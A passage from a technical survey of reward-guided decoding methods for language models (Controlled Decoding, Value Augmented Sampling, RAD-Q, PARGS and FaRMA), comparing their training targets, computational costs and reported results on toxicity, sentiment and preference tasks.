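L_Q = ½ · Σ_t ( V_θ(s_t) − target_t )²

where

target_t = Σ_v π(v | s_t) · V_θ(s_t, v) if the answer is unfinished

target_t = r(x, y) if s_t is the finished answer

Training treats the target as a fixed number, even though it comes from the scorer's own current weights. Suppose two next tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and current estimates of 0.2 and 0.9. The target is the probability-weighted average, 0.41, whichever token the recorded answer contains. As in ILQL, repeated updates carry the final reward back to earlier tokens, along with any errors in the estimates. Unlike ILQL, whose setting τ can pull values above the average, CD-Q keeps its target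 at the generator's average.

| | CD-FUDGE | CD-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Answers sampled from the generator | Answers from any source |
| Use of the reward model | One score per finished answer | One score per finished answer |
| Access to the generator | Sampling | Next-token probabilities at every position |
| Quality of the targets | Noisy but correct on average | Less noisy, but affected by the scorer's own errors |

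Both losses train the scorer to predict expected reward. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* argues that such a scorer is not guaranteed to prefer prefixes that lead to the best full answer.

### From single tokens to blocks

At the token level, the decoder multiplies π(v | s) by exp(β · V(s, v)), as in the rule derived earlier. Mudgal and colleagues count one call to the scorer for each generated token, which implies a Q-style output layer.

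The other use is the block-by-block search described earlier, in which the generator writes K continuations of M tokens in each round and the scorer picks the best one to keep. If M is as long as the whole answer, this is best-of-N with the scorer in place of the reward model. If M is 1, the search chooses at every token, as token-level guidance does, but it keeps the best of K sampled tokens instead of reweighting the whole vocabulary.

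Block selection can use a small K because it makes a choice at every block. Mudgal and colleagues bound its KL divergence from the generator by multiplying the best-of-N formula by the number of blocks. For an answer of three blocks with K = 6, the bound is 3 × 0.96 = 2.88 nats. Best-of-50 has almost the same bound, 2.93 nats, but the generator has to write 50 full answers, while block selection needs the equivalent of six.

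The expected reward is a sensible score for this kind of search. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), it is optimal when a search commits to one prefix and returns one completion of it, though with a learned estimate there is generally no guarantee that the discarded blocks were worse.

A head on the generator could score these blocks without extra trunk passes, but the saving would be modest. The scorer and the generator process the same number of tokens, so if they are the same size, a head that needed no computation would save about half of the total computation. It would save less than half of the time, because a separate scorer can read a finished block in parallel, while the generator has to write it token by token.

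### How large the scorer was and how well it worked

Mudgal and colleagues used a separate network as the scorer, rather than a head on the generator. They fine-tuned it from PaLM 2-XXS, which was also the generator in the main experiments and the starting point for the reward models. The scorer is therefore small only compared with the larger generators they tried later, and a pass through it takes as much compute as a pass through the reward model. Its advantage over the reward model is that training makes its scores meaningful for unfinished text.

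The fine-tuned baselines were PPO, which applies reinforcement learning against the reward model, and DPO and IPO, which train on pairs of answers. For DPO and IPO, Mudgal and colleagues generated new pairs with the model being trained and used the rewards to pick the better answer in each pair. They compared methods by the reward or win rate reached at a given KL divergence.

The first experiment used answer length as the reward. A program can measure length exactly, so over-optimisation could not distort the result. Token-level guidance with either scorer produced longer answers than PPO, DPO or IPO at the same KL divergence. Block selection with CD-Q did better still and matched best-of-N, with K = 6 giving about the same length and divergence as best-of-50. Block selection with CD-FUDGE did much worse. When Mudgal and colleagues used both scorers to predict the length of finished answers,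 CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier, and they suspect this noise explains its weaker result.

The second experiment used a reward model trained on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, with the larger PaLM 2-L as judge. Token-level guidance improved little on the baselines. Block selection improved on them substantially with both scorers, but neither scorer matched best-of-N. For summaries of Reddit posts, block selection with CD-Q beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-N.

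The scorers' lower accuracy probably explains part of that shortfall. On 1,500 held-out pairs of complete answers, the reward model picked the answer people preferred in 70.9 per cent of cases, compared with 63.1 per cent for CD-Q and 62.9 per cent for CD-FUDGE. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the scorers had less than two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing, even on finished text, where they didn't have to predict what came next. Mudgal and colleagues attribute this to noise in the training data.

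Controlled Decoding also tested different block lengths, stopping at 32 tokens because longer blocks would have lost the efficiency advantage over best-of-N. Shorter blocks generally gave a lower win rate for the same divergence. On a preference reward, then, the results improve as the method moves from token-level guidance toward best-of-N.

To test whether the scorer depends on its generator, Controlled Decoding used the CD-Q scorer with larger PaLM 2 models without retraining it. It performed about as well as best-of-N, both with PaLM 2-S for length and with PaLM 2-XS for helpfulness and harmlessness. The scorer was still predicting the average reward for answers finished by PaLM 2-XXS, not by the larger models. Their endings must have been similar enough for this not to matter much, which may be more likely within one family of models. A head trained on one model's hidden states could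 not be transferred to another model this way.

The scorer also worked on a generator already fine-tuned with DPO. DPO and block selection each contributed about 2.5 nats of divergence, and together they needed K = 8 to roughly match block selection alone at K = 32. But with K fixed at 4 on the helpfulness task, adding best-of-N to the DPO model worked as well as adding block selection, whose remaining advantage there is that the user sees text sooner.

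Decoding can also combine separate scorers by adding their scores. Guidance towards helpful and harmless answers made the answers longer. Mudgal and colleagues corrected this during decoding by giving the length scorer a negative weight, which lowered the win rate. A fine-tuned model would need new training for every such combination.

### Value Augmented Sampling

Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) independently developed a similar method in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*. They also froze the generator, usually a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on examples of the task. In most experiments, they trained a second 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with a linear head, updating only the head and small matrices added inside the model, known as LoRA adapters.

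The frozen generator produces all the training answers, and a reward model scores them. PPO also trains a value function, but the generator changes during training, so the correct values keep changing too. Han and colleagues argue that this makes PPO unstable and that a fixed generator removes the problem. But guided text can drift away from the generator's usual output, which is all the value function was trained on, so *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) retrains the value function on guided text.

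The training target, TD(λ), mixes the two approaches of Controlled Decoding. Without discounting, it works backwards from the end of the answer:

G_t = (1 − λ) · V_θ(s_{t+1}) + λ · G_{t+1}

with G equal to the reward at the last token. At λ = 1 every prefix gets the final reward, as in CD-FUDGE. At λ = 0 the target is the estimated value one token later, which resembles CD-Q except that it uses the token in the sampled answer and not an average over all possible tokens. Han and colleagues mostly used λ = 0.95. Setting it to 0 made the results slightly worse.

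Decoding scores the k most probable tokens V-style and gives all other tokens the average of those k scores. Results were considerably worse without this average. One likely reason is that unscored tokens then get a value of zero, which favours them whenever the real values are negative.

GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those of other methods on three qualities. The figures below are the percentages of comparisons Value Augmented Sampling won.

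| Opponent | Faithful to the source | Covers the main ideas | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided generator | 73.1 | 77.0 | 74.9 |
| PPO | 64.8 | 59.3 | 56.2 |
| FUDGE | 59.2 | 61.1 | 58.8 |
| Best-of-128 | 49.7 | 48.3 | 49.2 |

FUDGE was trained here on the dataset's human labels rather than the reward model, so its row can't be used to compare two ways of fitting the same reward. On conciseness, PPO reached a higher reward but lost the comparison, which is a small case of over-optimisation. In dialogue, Value Augmented Sampling won 55 per cent of comparisons with DPO and was again about level with best-of-128.

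Han and colleagues estimate that the method needs no more than a sixth of the computation of best-of-128. With k = 20 and a value model as large as the generator, each token takes 20 value-model passes plus the generator's own, which is the 21-fold computation worked out earlier. Best-of-128 takes at least 128 times as much computation as plain generation. The method does save computation, but best-of-21 would be a better comparison because it needs about the same amount, and 128 answers may well be more than these tasks need.

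A smaller value model reduces the computation further. Han and colleagues used the 1-billion-parameter Pythia to guide the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 in dialogue. By the same arithmetic, this takes about four times the computation of plain generation. The guided model still beat the unguided one in 68 per cent of comparisons, though it did worse than with the larger value model.

Pythia 1B also guided GPT-3.5, whose weights are not public, using the top five logits that OpenAI's API returned. The task was to call a home-search tool correctly. With one worked example in the prompt, this guidance raised the success rate from 62.8 to 84.5 per cent.

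The guided text earned higher rewards when the value model was more accurate. When the training set grew from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, the model's squared error on held-out prefixes fell from 0.852 to 0.676, and the average reward of the guided text rose from 0.287 to 0.411.

The experiment most relevant to a low-compute design is in an appendix, where Han and colleagues tried to eliminate the 20 passes. They gave the second LLaMA a Q-style linear head with 32,000 outputs, one per vocabulary token, but it did worse than the V-style model. They blame arbitrary scores for tokens that rarely occur in the training text, the same problem that DIRECTOR's and ILQL's penalties address. Averaging over all next tokens to form the target, as CD-Q does, brought these scores into training, and using only the sampled token worked much better. Restricting decoding to the most probable tokens also helped,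 with little difference between limits up to about 2,000.

The best version split the output into a value for the prefix and an adjustment for each token, trained with separate objectives. An untrained token then keeps an adjustment near zero and gets roughly the prefix's value. This version still did not match the V-style model. The second trunk was trainable in all these tests, so the task would presumably be harder for a head on a frozen trunk.

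### A 2026 test on the generator's own hidden states

In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used Controlled Decoding as a baseline and trained its value function on the generator's last hidden state. The scorer is therefore a head on a frozen generator, with no second language model. They used a CD-Q-type loss, with a target averaged over the generator's next-token probabilities. They compared this baseline with ARGS, which calls the full reward model for every candidate.

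With Qwen3-8B as the generator, the average reward on HH-RLHF prompts was 2.76 without guidance, 3.09 with the head and 3.23 with full scoring by ARGS, so the head achieved about 70 per cent of the ARGS gain. On SHP, a set of questions from Reddit, the averages were 2.95, 3.10 and 3.26, so the head achieved about half the gain. The same reward model both guided and graded the text. The head could save a lot of time, because ARGS took 29.5 seconds per answer with 10 candidates and 54.7 seconds with 20, which suggests that reward scoring takes up about 85 per cent of the time with 10.

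The head improved when Wang and colleagues changed the rewards it learned from. They replaced each reward r with

B · σ( α · (r − m) )

where B is an upper limit, α sets the steepness and m is a threshold for each prompt, estimated from ten sampled answers. This pushes good answers towards B and poor ones towards zero, which counteracts a generator that strongly favours the poor ones. Because the change happens before training, decoding takes no longer. The average reward, still measured on the original scale, rose to 3.23 on HH-RLHF and 3.37 on SHP. The head now equalled ARGS with ordinary rewards on one dataset and beat it on the other, though ARGS with the same change stayed slightly ahead on both. GPT-4 rated the answers as good as or better than those of the unmodified head in 69 and 64 per cent of cases, a measure that counts ties as successes.

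The head failed with Llama3-8B-Instruct. Under one reward model, turning on guidance lowered the average reward, and stronger guidance lowered it further. Under another, the best setting raised the reward by only 0.06. Neither doubling the training data nor changing the learning rate or architecture helped. By contrast, ARGS raised the reward from −0.24 to 1.87 on HH-RLHF.

Wang and colleagues suspect that Llama's answers to the test prompts differed too much from those in training for the value function to generalise, and they call the failure a fundamental limitation of Controlled Decoding. That conclusion seems too broad, because Han and colleagues improved Llama-2's dialogue on the same kind of data with a value model that had its own trainable trunk. The problem may be the hidden states that the head relied on. Training both kinds of scorer on the same generator, data and rewards would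 settle the question, but nobody has done this yet.

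## Copying a reward model into a low-rank head (RAD-Q)

Compared with the designs covered so far, RAD-Q more directly tests whether a scorer that needs little computation can replace one that needs more. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) first called it ARM in *Efficient Controlled Language Generation with Low-Rank Autoregressive Reward Models*, and it became RAD-Q in the 2025 journal version. They trained it by distillation, fitting a student model to the scores of a teacher, in this case RAD, and then used both models to guide the same frozen generator.

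### The teacher

For the toxicity version of RAD, Deng and Raffel fine-tuned GPT-2 Small in 2023 on two million online comments that people had rated between 0 and 1. As in FUDGE, the rating of the full text applies to every prefix:

L = Σ_t t · ( r_t − y )² / (1 + 2 + … + l)

Here r_t is the prediction after t tokens, y the rating of the full comment and l its length. In a four-token comment, the prefixes get 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the weight in the loss. Early prefixes count for less, which makes sense because the first word of a comment is a poor guide to its rating. On held-out comments the trained model had a squared error of 0.0147, or a typical error of about 0.12.

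Deng and Raffel tested RAD on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 prompts, sampling 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. The Perspective API, an online toxicity classifier, scored each continuation. The toxic rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5. As a rough measure of fluency, they also computed perplexity under a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Perplexity is lower when GPT-2 XL gives the text a higher probability.

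Without guidance, the toxic rate was 25.7 per cent and the perplexity 11.3. With 20 candidates per token and β = 100, RAD reduced the toxic rate to 0.5 per cent at a perplexity of 13.7. DExperts, which steers with two attribute-specific language models, reached 2.1 per cent, but at a perplexity of 32.4. Quark, which fine-tunes the generator using Perspective's own scores, reached 3.5 per cent at a perplexity of 12.5, though its toxic rate was measured with an older version of the API.

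Adding more candidates brought almost no benefit. Going from 20 to 50 at β = 100 left toxicity nearly unchanged and raised perplexity to 19.0. On the sentiment task, 50 candidates gave more positive but less fluent text at any given β. At a perplexity of about 25, 53 per cent of continuations of negative prompts were positive with 20 candidates, and 52 per cent with 50. The main benefit here of a student that can score the whole vocabulary at once is therefore speed.

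### The student's formula

The student gives candidate token v after prefix s the score

r(v | s) = ⟨h(s), w⟩ + ⟨h(s), W e(v)⟩

The angle brackets stand for a dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The symbols are:

- h(s), the hidden state that the student's trunk computes for the prefix, with d numbers.
- e(v), the output embedding of token v. This is the vector that an ordinary language model multiplies by h(s) to get the token's logit.
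- w, a learned vector of d numbers. Its dot product with h(s) is a baseline score for the prefix.
- W, a learned d × d matrix. It determines how much each token raises or lowers the baseline.

For example, take d = 2, h = (1, 2) and w = (0.3, 0.1), which gives a baseline of 0.5. Let W have zeros on its diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere. Multiplying h by W gives (0.2, 0.1). A token with embedding (1, 0) has an adjustment of 0.2 and a total score of 0.7, and a token with embedding (0, −1) has an adjustment of −0.1 and a total score of 0.4.

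The baseline cancels in the softmax, as V does in ILQL, but during training it lets W mainly represent the differences between tokens.

With d = 4,096, as in LLaMA 7B, multiplying h by W takes about 16.8 million multiplications. Scoring 20 candidates adds 20 dot products, or about 82,000 more multiplications. The total is about 0.26 per cent of the 6.4 billion multiplications in one pass through LLaMA 7B. The products W e(v) don't depend on the prefix, so an engineer could also compute them once for the whole vocabulary and store them in a table as large as an ordinary output layer. Decoding would then need only the dot products.

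These figures cover the head alone. The student also has to compute h(s), and in RAD-Q that takes a pass through a second trunk.

RAD-Q learns one matrix shared by all tokens and uses their embeddings to distinguish them, whereas DIRECTOR's classifier learns a separate row of weights for each token. If "idiot" occurs in the training comments, a rarer insult that doesn't occur there but has a similar embedding still gets a similar adjustment.

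### Training the student

The distillation loss is the squared difference between the two models' scores:

( r(v | s) − r_teacher(s, v) )²

The token v is the one that follows s in the training text. RAD can score all the prefixes of a comment in a single pass, so computing these targets takes little compute. However, the student is never trained on the scores RAD would give other candidates at the same position, although decoding depends on comparing them. Querying RAD for 20 candidates per position would provide those scores, but the teacher's part of the training would take about 20 times as much compute.

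Troshin and colleagues penalise adjustments to the other tokens. At each position, they draw one token at random from the vocabulary and add the square of its adjustment to the loss. This pulls unfamiliar tokens towards the baseline, much as DIRECTOR's penalty pulls unlabelled outputs towards 0.5. In a test on the toxicity task, the penalty made the guided text more fluent.

They also trained a version without the teacher, using the human ratings and RAD's own weighted loss. It has the same architecture as the distilled student, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of the formula from that of distillation.

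The student's trunk starts as a copy of GPT-2 Small or the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. Training updates w, W and the whole trunk except the embeddings. Keeping the embeddings fixed is meant to help with tokens that don't appear in the training text. On the toxicity data, the trunk feeds seven pairs of w and W, one for each kind of rating (such as insult or threat), but decoding uses only the overall toxicity score.

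### The reward matrix and its rank

Troshin and colleagues use the term "reward matrix" for a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every vocabulary token, where each cell holds the reward for adding that token to that prefix. A reward model has to predict every cell from training data that covers only a few cells per row, because most prefixes in the data occur only once. When the same prefix and token occur in several comments, the prediction that minimizes the squared loss is the weighted average of those comments' ratings. For example, if the two-token text "you people" opens a four-token comment rated 0 and a nine-token comment rated 1, the weights are 2/10 and 2/45, and the best prediction is about 0.18.

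The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows. The student's matrix can't have a rank above d, and the proof takes three steps:

1. Collect the two terms of the formula into one, which gives r(v | s) = ⟨h(s), a(v)⟩ with a(v) = w + W e(v).
2. Stack the hidden states of N prefixes as the rows of a matrix H, with N rows and d columns. Set the vectors a(v) side by side as the columns of a matrix A, with d rows. The table of scores is the product HA.
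3. Every row of HA is a weighted sum of the d rows of A, so at most d rows can be independent.

The argument applies to both frozen and trained trunks because it doesn't depend on how the trunk computes h(s). It doesn't apply to RAD, because RAD feeds the candidate through all its layers. This mixes the prefix and candidate non-linearly, so the scores don't split into a product of two small matrices.

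Whether the rank limit matters depends on the reward. If each token has a fixed reward whatever came before, as with a list of banned words, every row of the table is the same and the rank is one. A fixed addition to each token's logit would then be enough.

By contrast, rewarding the right name can produce a high-rank table. Suppose 1,000 prefixes each introduce a different person, and the 1,000 possible next tokens are their names. The reward is 1 for the right name and 0 for any other, so the table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. No row is a combination of the others, so the rank is 1,000, and a student with d = 768 can't reproduce the table exactly.

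Troshin and colleagues fitted RAD and RAD-Q to an artificial table with a similar structure. It had 1,024 rows and columns, with ones on the diagonal, zeros below it and blanks above. The determinant is 1 whatever values fill the blanks, so the rank is always 1,024. RAD fitted the known cells with a mean squared error below 0.000005, while RAD-Q's error stayed above 0.0001.

An error of 0.0001 corresponds to a typical miss of only 0.01, so a head that falls short of the required rank may still be accurate enough. In the names example, one could give each name a random direction in 768 dimensions. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, while its dot product with another name's direction is typically about 0.04 in size. The scores aren't exact, but the right name has the highest score by a wide margin in nearly every row.

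### Measured ranks

Troshin and colleagues then measured the rank of the matrix of RAD's actual scores for every vocabulary token after each of a sample of prefixes from the training data. For both toxicity and sentiment, the rank tended to stay below the model's hidden size. (They give this as 764, though Deng and Raffel list 768 for GPT-2 Small.) So RAD seems not to use the flexibility that makes it require so much computation.

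The measured rank depends on a cutoff. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Singular values computed in finite precision are almost never exactly zero, so the standard software routine ignores patterns whose singular value is below the larger dimension of the matrix times the machine precision times the largest singular value. With 32-bit numbers and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this cutoff is at least 0.6 per cent of the largest singular value. The strongest pattern is probably just the average reward, so the cutoff could hide differences in reward that matter once the decoder multiplies them by 100.

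They also checked how well low-rank tables can fit the training ratings. When a prefix has only one recorded continuation, its row has only one known cell. Copying that value across each such row gives a rank-one table that fits them all perfectly. They therefore set these prefixes aside, since together they add at most one to the rank, and fitted the rest.

| Rank allowed | Mean squared error, toxicity | Mean squared error, sentiment |
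|---|---|---|
| 0 (predicts zero everywhere) | 4.6 × 10⁻² | 4.9 × 10⁻¹ |
| 255 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 511 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 767 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

Even at rank 255, the error on the toxicity data is about 400 times smaller than RAD's error on held-out comments, so the rank limit is not what keeps a scorer of this size from predicting the ratings.

However, the test fits a separate vector to each prefix, whereas the student has to compute that vector from the text. The test also covers only recorded cells, and Troshin and colleagues point out that the full reward matrix need not have low rank. Missing cells make low-rank solutions easier to find. Troshin and colleagues prove that erasing a single cell from a random square matrix almost always allows a completion of lower rank. RAD may have learned low-rank scores partly because its training data contained no alternative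 continuations for most prefixes.

### Detoxification

The toxicity test used the same generator, prompts and measures as RAD's. The table gives results for 20 candidates per token.

| Scorer | β | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD (teacher) | 10 | 0.265 | 7.7% | 11.73 |
| RAD (teacher) | 50 | 0.184 | 1.4% | 12.09 |
| RAD (teacher) | 100 | 0.149 | 0.5% | 12.64 |
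| RAD (teacher) | 300 | 0.099 | 0.1% | 19.08 |
| RAD-Q, distilled | 10 | 0.301 | 13.9% | 11.70 |
| RAD-Q, distilled | 50 | 0.212 | 4.3% | 11.98 |
| RAD-Q, distilled | 100 | 0.160 | 1.9% | 12.67 |
| RAD-Q, distilled | 300 | 0.097 | 0.2% | 24.53 |
| RAD-Q, trained on ratings | 10 | 0.278 | 9.7% | 11.71 |
| RAD-Q, trained on ratings | 50 | 0.185 | 1.4% | 12.26 |
| RAD-Q, trained on ratings | 100 | 0.143 | 0.4% | 14.79 |
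| RAD-Q, trained on ratings | 300 | 0.102 | 0.2% | 45.82 |

Average maximum toxicity is the toxicity score of the most toxic of the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. At moderate settings of β, the distilled student steers more weakly than its teacher. Troshin and colleagues describe the two as on par because they compare the whole trade-off between toxicity and fluency, and a user can always raise β. By that standard, the claim roughly holds up to β = 100, where the perplexities are almost equal and the student reduces average maximum toxicity by about 95 per cent as much as the teacher does. At β = 300, toxicity is similar but the student's text is noticeably less fluent.

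The distilled student compares less favorably with RAD on toxic rate. At β = 100, nearly four times as many prompts led to at least one toxic continuation with the student as with RAD. Weaker steering doesn't fully explain this, because the student at β = 100 has lower average toxicity than RAD at β = 50 but a higher toxic rate. The student seems to let through more of the worst cases.

Distillation itself seems a likely explanation, because training with squared error tends to pull extreme predictions towards the average, and this affects a distilled student twice, once through its teacher's training and once through its own. The rank limit can't be the explanation, because the student trained on ratings has the same limit and almost exactly matches RAD at β = 50. Distillation does help at high guidance strengths, where the student trained on ratings loses fluency much faster than the distilled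 one.

The gap was smaller under an open-source toxicity classifier based on RoBERTa. At β = 100, the toxic rate was 5.2 per cent for RAD, 7.0 per cent for the distilled student and 6.3 per cent for the student trained on ratings. RAD's rate is ten times the rate measured with Perspective, so the order of the methods is more informative than the percentages.

No setting rules out toxic text. For one prompt that quoted a threatening text message, the most toxic of the student's 25 continuations scored 0.89 at β = 50 and 0.24 at β = 300.

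Troshin and colleagues repeated the test on LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, training both teacher and student from TinyLlama. With the 13-billion-parameter generator and β = 100, the toxic rate was 0.4 per cent for RAD and 1.3 per cent for the student, whose text was somewhat more fluent. In Deng and Raffel's experiments, RAD with a GPT-2 scorer had a toxic rate of 7.3 per cent on the first LLaMA model of that size at the same β. TinyLlama uses the same tokens as LLaMA-2, so the improvement fits their view that mismatched tokenization had weakened RAD. However, the new scorer also has about nine times as many parameters. A head on the generator's own hidden states never has this mismatch, because it uses the generator's tokens.

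### Sentiment

The sentiment task was to continue negative prompts in a positive tone. A DistilBERT classifier trained on SST-2, a set of film reviews, scored the results. RAD's reward model was also trained on SST-2, so the two models probably share some biases.

The student again steered more weakly at low strength. With β = 10 and 20 candidates, 12.9 per cent of its continuations were positive, compared with 19.9 per cent for RAD. But the distilled student had a better trade-off between positivity and fluency than its teacher, RAD. It made 49.8 per cent of continuations positive at a perplexity of 18.0, while RAD made 48.5 per cent positive at 20.4. The student trained on ratings had the worst trade-off, with 47.2 per cent positive at 23.1.

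A perfect copy could not outperform RAD, so the student's scores must differ from RAD's in a way that happens to help. One possible cause is the penalty that pulls unfamiliar tokens towards the baseline, since RAD has no such penalty. If RAD mistakenly gives some odd tokens high scores, decoding with a student that smooths them out will produce better text, even though the student agrees with RAD less. The trade-off curves therefore show that the student is a good scorer, but they are only indirect evidence of how faithfully it copies RAD. Comparing how the two models rank the same candidates would measure this directly.

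### How much computation it saves

Deng and Raffel estimate that one pass through GPT-2 Small takes 0.17 billion operations per token, and one through GPT-2 Large takes 1.42 billion. RAD-Q therefore needs about 1.12 times the computation of unguided generation, compared with 3.4 times for RAD with 20 candidates. The same calculation for LLaMA-2 7B and TinyLlama gives about 1.2 times for RAD-Q and a little over four times for RAD. RAD can process its candidates in parallel, so switching to RAD-Q will reduce elapsed time by less than it reduces computation.

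Moving from V-style to Q-style scoring removes 95 per cent of the scoring work. What remains is only 12 to 16 per cent of the generator's computation in these pairings. Replacing the student's trunk with the generator's own would remove most of that and free the memory that a second model takes up. These savings are useful, but perhaps not enough to justify a much weaker scorer.

### Whether the trunk can stay frozen

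The RAD-Q results don't show how much weaker a head on a frozen trunk would be, because RAD-Q's trunk was trainable. Training could reshape h(s) until a linear formula was enough to predict toxicity from it. This may be why replacing the linear adjustment with a small non-linear network made almost no difference in Troshin and colleagues' tests. On a frozen generator, h(s) contains whatever helps to predict the next token, and only w and W can adapt, so a non-linear head might be more useful.

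*Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) introduces LM-Steer, which multiplies each output embedding e(v) of a language model by a learned d × d matrix W and adds ε times the result to the embedding. This adds ε · ⟨h(s), W e(v)⟩ to the token's logit, which is RAD-Q's adjustment computed from the generator's own hidden state. LM-Steer matched or outperformed the leading control methods of the time on detoxification and sentiment control, so for these two attributes the hidden states of an ordinary language model seem to contain enough information for a formula of this kind. A W trained on a frozen generator to imitate RAD has not yet been tested against RAD and RAD-Q.

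*Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) drops the linear formula. It attaches a scoring head to a frozen generator that writes codes for recommended items instead of prose. The head looks up an embedding for each candidate code in its own table, and a three-layer non-linear network combines the prefix and candidate features into a score. This network isn't subject to the rank limit, and running it for every candidate still takes far less computation than running a trunk. However, because the embedding table is separate, the head can't use the similarities between tokens that the generator has already learned.

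### From toxicity to general preferences

Toxicity and sentiment are easy cases for a low-rank scorer. Both often depend on single words, so the reward matrix resembles the rank-one matrix that a banned-word list would produce, with some corrections for context. The tests also stop after 20 tokens, so the scorer never has to predict far ahead. Deng and Raffel note that their two tasks explore only some of RAD's capabilities, and they leave instruction following to future work. Troshin and colleagues add that some kinds of toxicity might need a high rank.

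Whether an answer is helpful depends much more on the prompt. "Paris" is a good next token after a question about the capital of France and a bad one after almost any other question, so the reward matrix looks more like the table of names. Even so, the rank limit may not be the main obstacle. A language model's logits are also a hidden state times an embedding, so they have nearly the same limit, yet language models easily repeat the right name from a prompt. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck and have developed ways around it.

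A harder problem is that h(s) has to contain a forecast of how good each continuation will be. This may be why Han and colleagues' best Q-style model performed worse than their V-style one, despite using a similar baseline and adjustment. They did not train the Q-style model on the V-style model's scores, and doing so might close the gap.

Researchers have started to build token-level scorers for rules that depend on the prompt. *SyRuP* (2026) trains a reward head to score how well each plausible next token follows the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. During decoding, it adds this reward to the token's logit, along with the change in the generator's logits when the system prompt replaces a neutral one. Among one-pass scorers, *GenARM* targets general human preferences and uses a full language model as the reward model.

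## Reward models that score every next token in one pass

General preferences may need a more capable scorer than a small student like RAD-Q. One option is a full-size reward model that is called only once per token. Two 2025 designs, FaRMA (from *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*) and *GenARM*, do this. Both leave the generator frozen and train a second language model on pairs of answers labelled with the better one. This second model learns the reward directly from the labels, whereas RAD-Q copies a teacher. Both designs are also meant to fix a weakness in ARGS, which scores unfinished answers with a reward model trained only on finished ones.

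### Why a reward model can misjudge half an answer

The Bradley–Terry loss compares the scores of two finished answers. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues prove that a reward model can minimise this loss and still give unfinished answers any score, because the loss doesn't include those scores.

For example, suppose raters prefer "Ice it" to "Ignore it" as advice for a sprained ankle. The three reward models below have the same loss on this pair.

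| Reward model | "Ice" | "Ignore" | "Ice it" | "Ignore it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Silent until the end | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Misleading | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The sensible model steers the decoder towards "Ice". The silent model, which matches an example in the paper, gives both words the same multiplier, so the decoder follows the generator until the last token. By then, the important choice has already been made. At β = 1, the misleading model multiplies the odds of "Ignore" over "Ice" by e², or about 7.4.

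Real reward models are rarely this bad, because they use the same weights for short and long texts, and ARGS does raise rewards in practice. But the problem seems to show up in longer answers. When Xu, Sehwag and colleagues ran ARGS as a baseline for *GenARM* on AlpacaEval 2, its usual reward weight of 1.5 produced gibberish, so they lowered it to 0.4.

### Training on unfinished answers

The remedy in *A Critical Look* is a method called PARGS, which also trains the reward model on prefixes. If answer w beat answer l, the first i tokens of w count as better than the first i tokens of l:

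L_i = −log σ( r(x, w_1…i) − r(x, l_1…i) )

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the logistic function of the difference between two prefixes' scores equals the probability, in the preference data, that an answer starting with the first prefix beats an answer starting with the second. Rashid and colleagues sampled 1.5 to 2 prefix pairs for each pair of full answers and found no benefit from sampling more.

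The method still doesn't reproduce the distribution that the usual objective asks for. For prefixes of length i, let p_i be the distribution that reweights the generator by exp(β · r). The PARGS rule for the next token is proportional to

p_i(s, v) / p_{i−1}(s)

For this to describe one consistent distribution over answers, p_{i−1}(s) would have to equal the sum of p_i(s, v) over all next tokens v. Training does not enforce this, so each length has its own optimal policy. Rashid and colleagues accept the mismatch to keep the method practical, since the exact token probabilities are intractable.

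In summarising Reddit posts with GPT-2 Large, PARGS achieved an average reward of 2.36, as measured by a separate model, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and 2.2 for best-of-10. GPT-4 rated its summaries above those of ARGS in 73 per cent of comparisons. In dialogue, with Llama-2 7B and a reward model about one-twentieth of its size, PARGS scored −0.88. The next-best method that writes a single answer with a frozen generator scored −0.97, but best-of-10 scored 0.17. So training on prefixes helps, but in dialogue PARGS still scored far below choosing among finished answers. PARGS is also V-style, and with ten candidates it needs ten evaluations per token.

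### One call for the whole vocabulary

FaRMA removes those repeated evaluations. Its reward model has the same architecture as an ordinary language model, but its output layer produces rewards instead of logits. The model reads the prefix s once and returns a score V(v | s) for every token v in the vocabulary. The decoder adds β · V(v | s) to each token's log-probability. The score of a finished answer is the score the model gives its last token after reading everything before it.

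Training alternates between two losses. One is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on finished answers. The other ties the score of a prefix to its best continuation:

½ · ( V(v | s) − max_u V(u | s, v) )²

Suppose the model gives token v a score of 0.4, then scores the possible next tokens at 0.9, 0.1 and −0.3. The target for v is the highest of these, 0.9, so the loss is 0.125 and the update raises v's score. Repeated updates carry the reward of the best finished answer back to the early tokens. FaRMA gets all the next-token scores in one pass, whereas a V-style model would need a separate pass for every token in the vocabulary to find the maximum.

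Rashid and colleagues argue that the maximum is a better target than the ones PARGS and Controlled Decoding use. A prefix's PARGS score depends on which comparisons are in the data. Suppose the best answer starts with prefix A and beats an answer starting with B, but the B answer beats two weak answers that also start with A. Then A wins one comparison in three, and PARGS scores it 0.69 below B, although A leads to the best answer.

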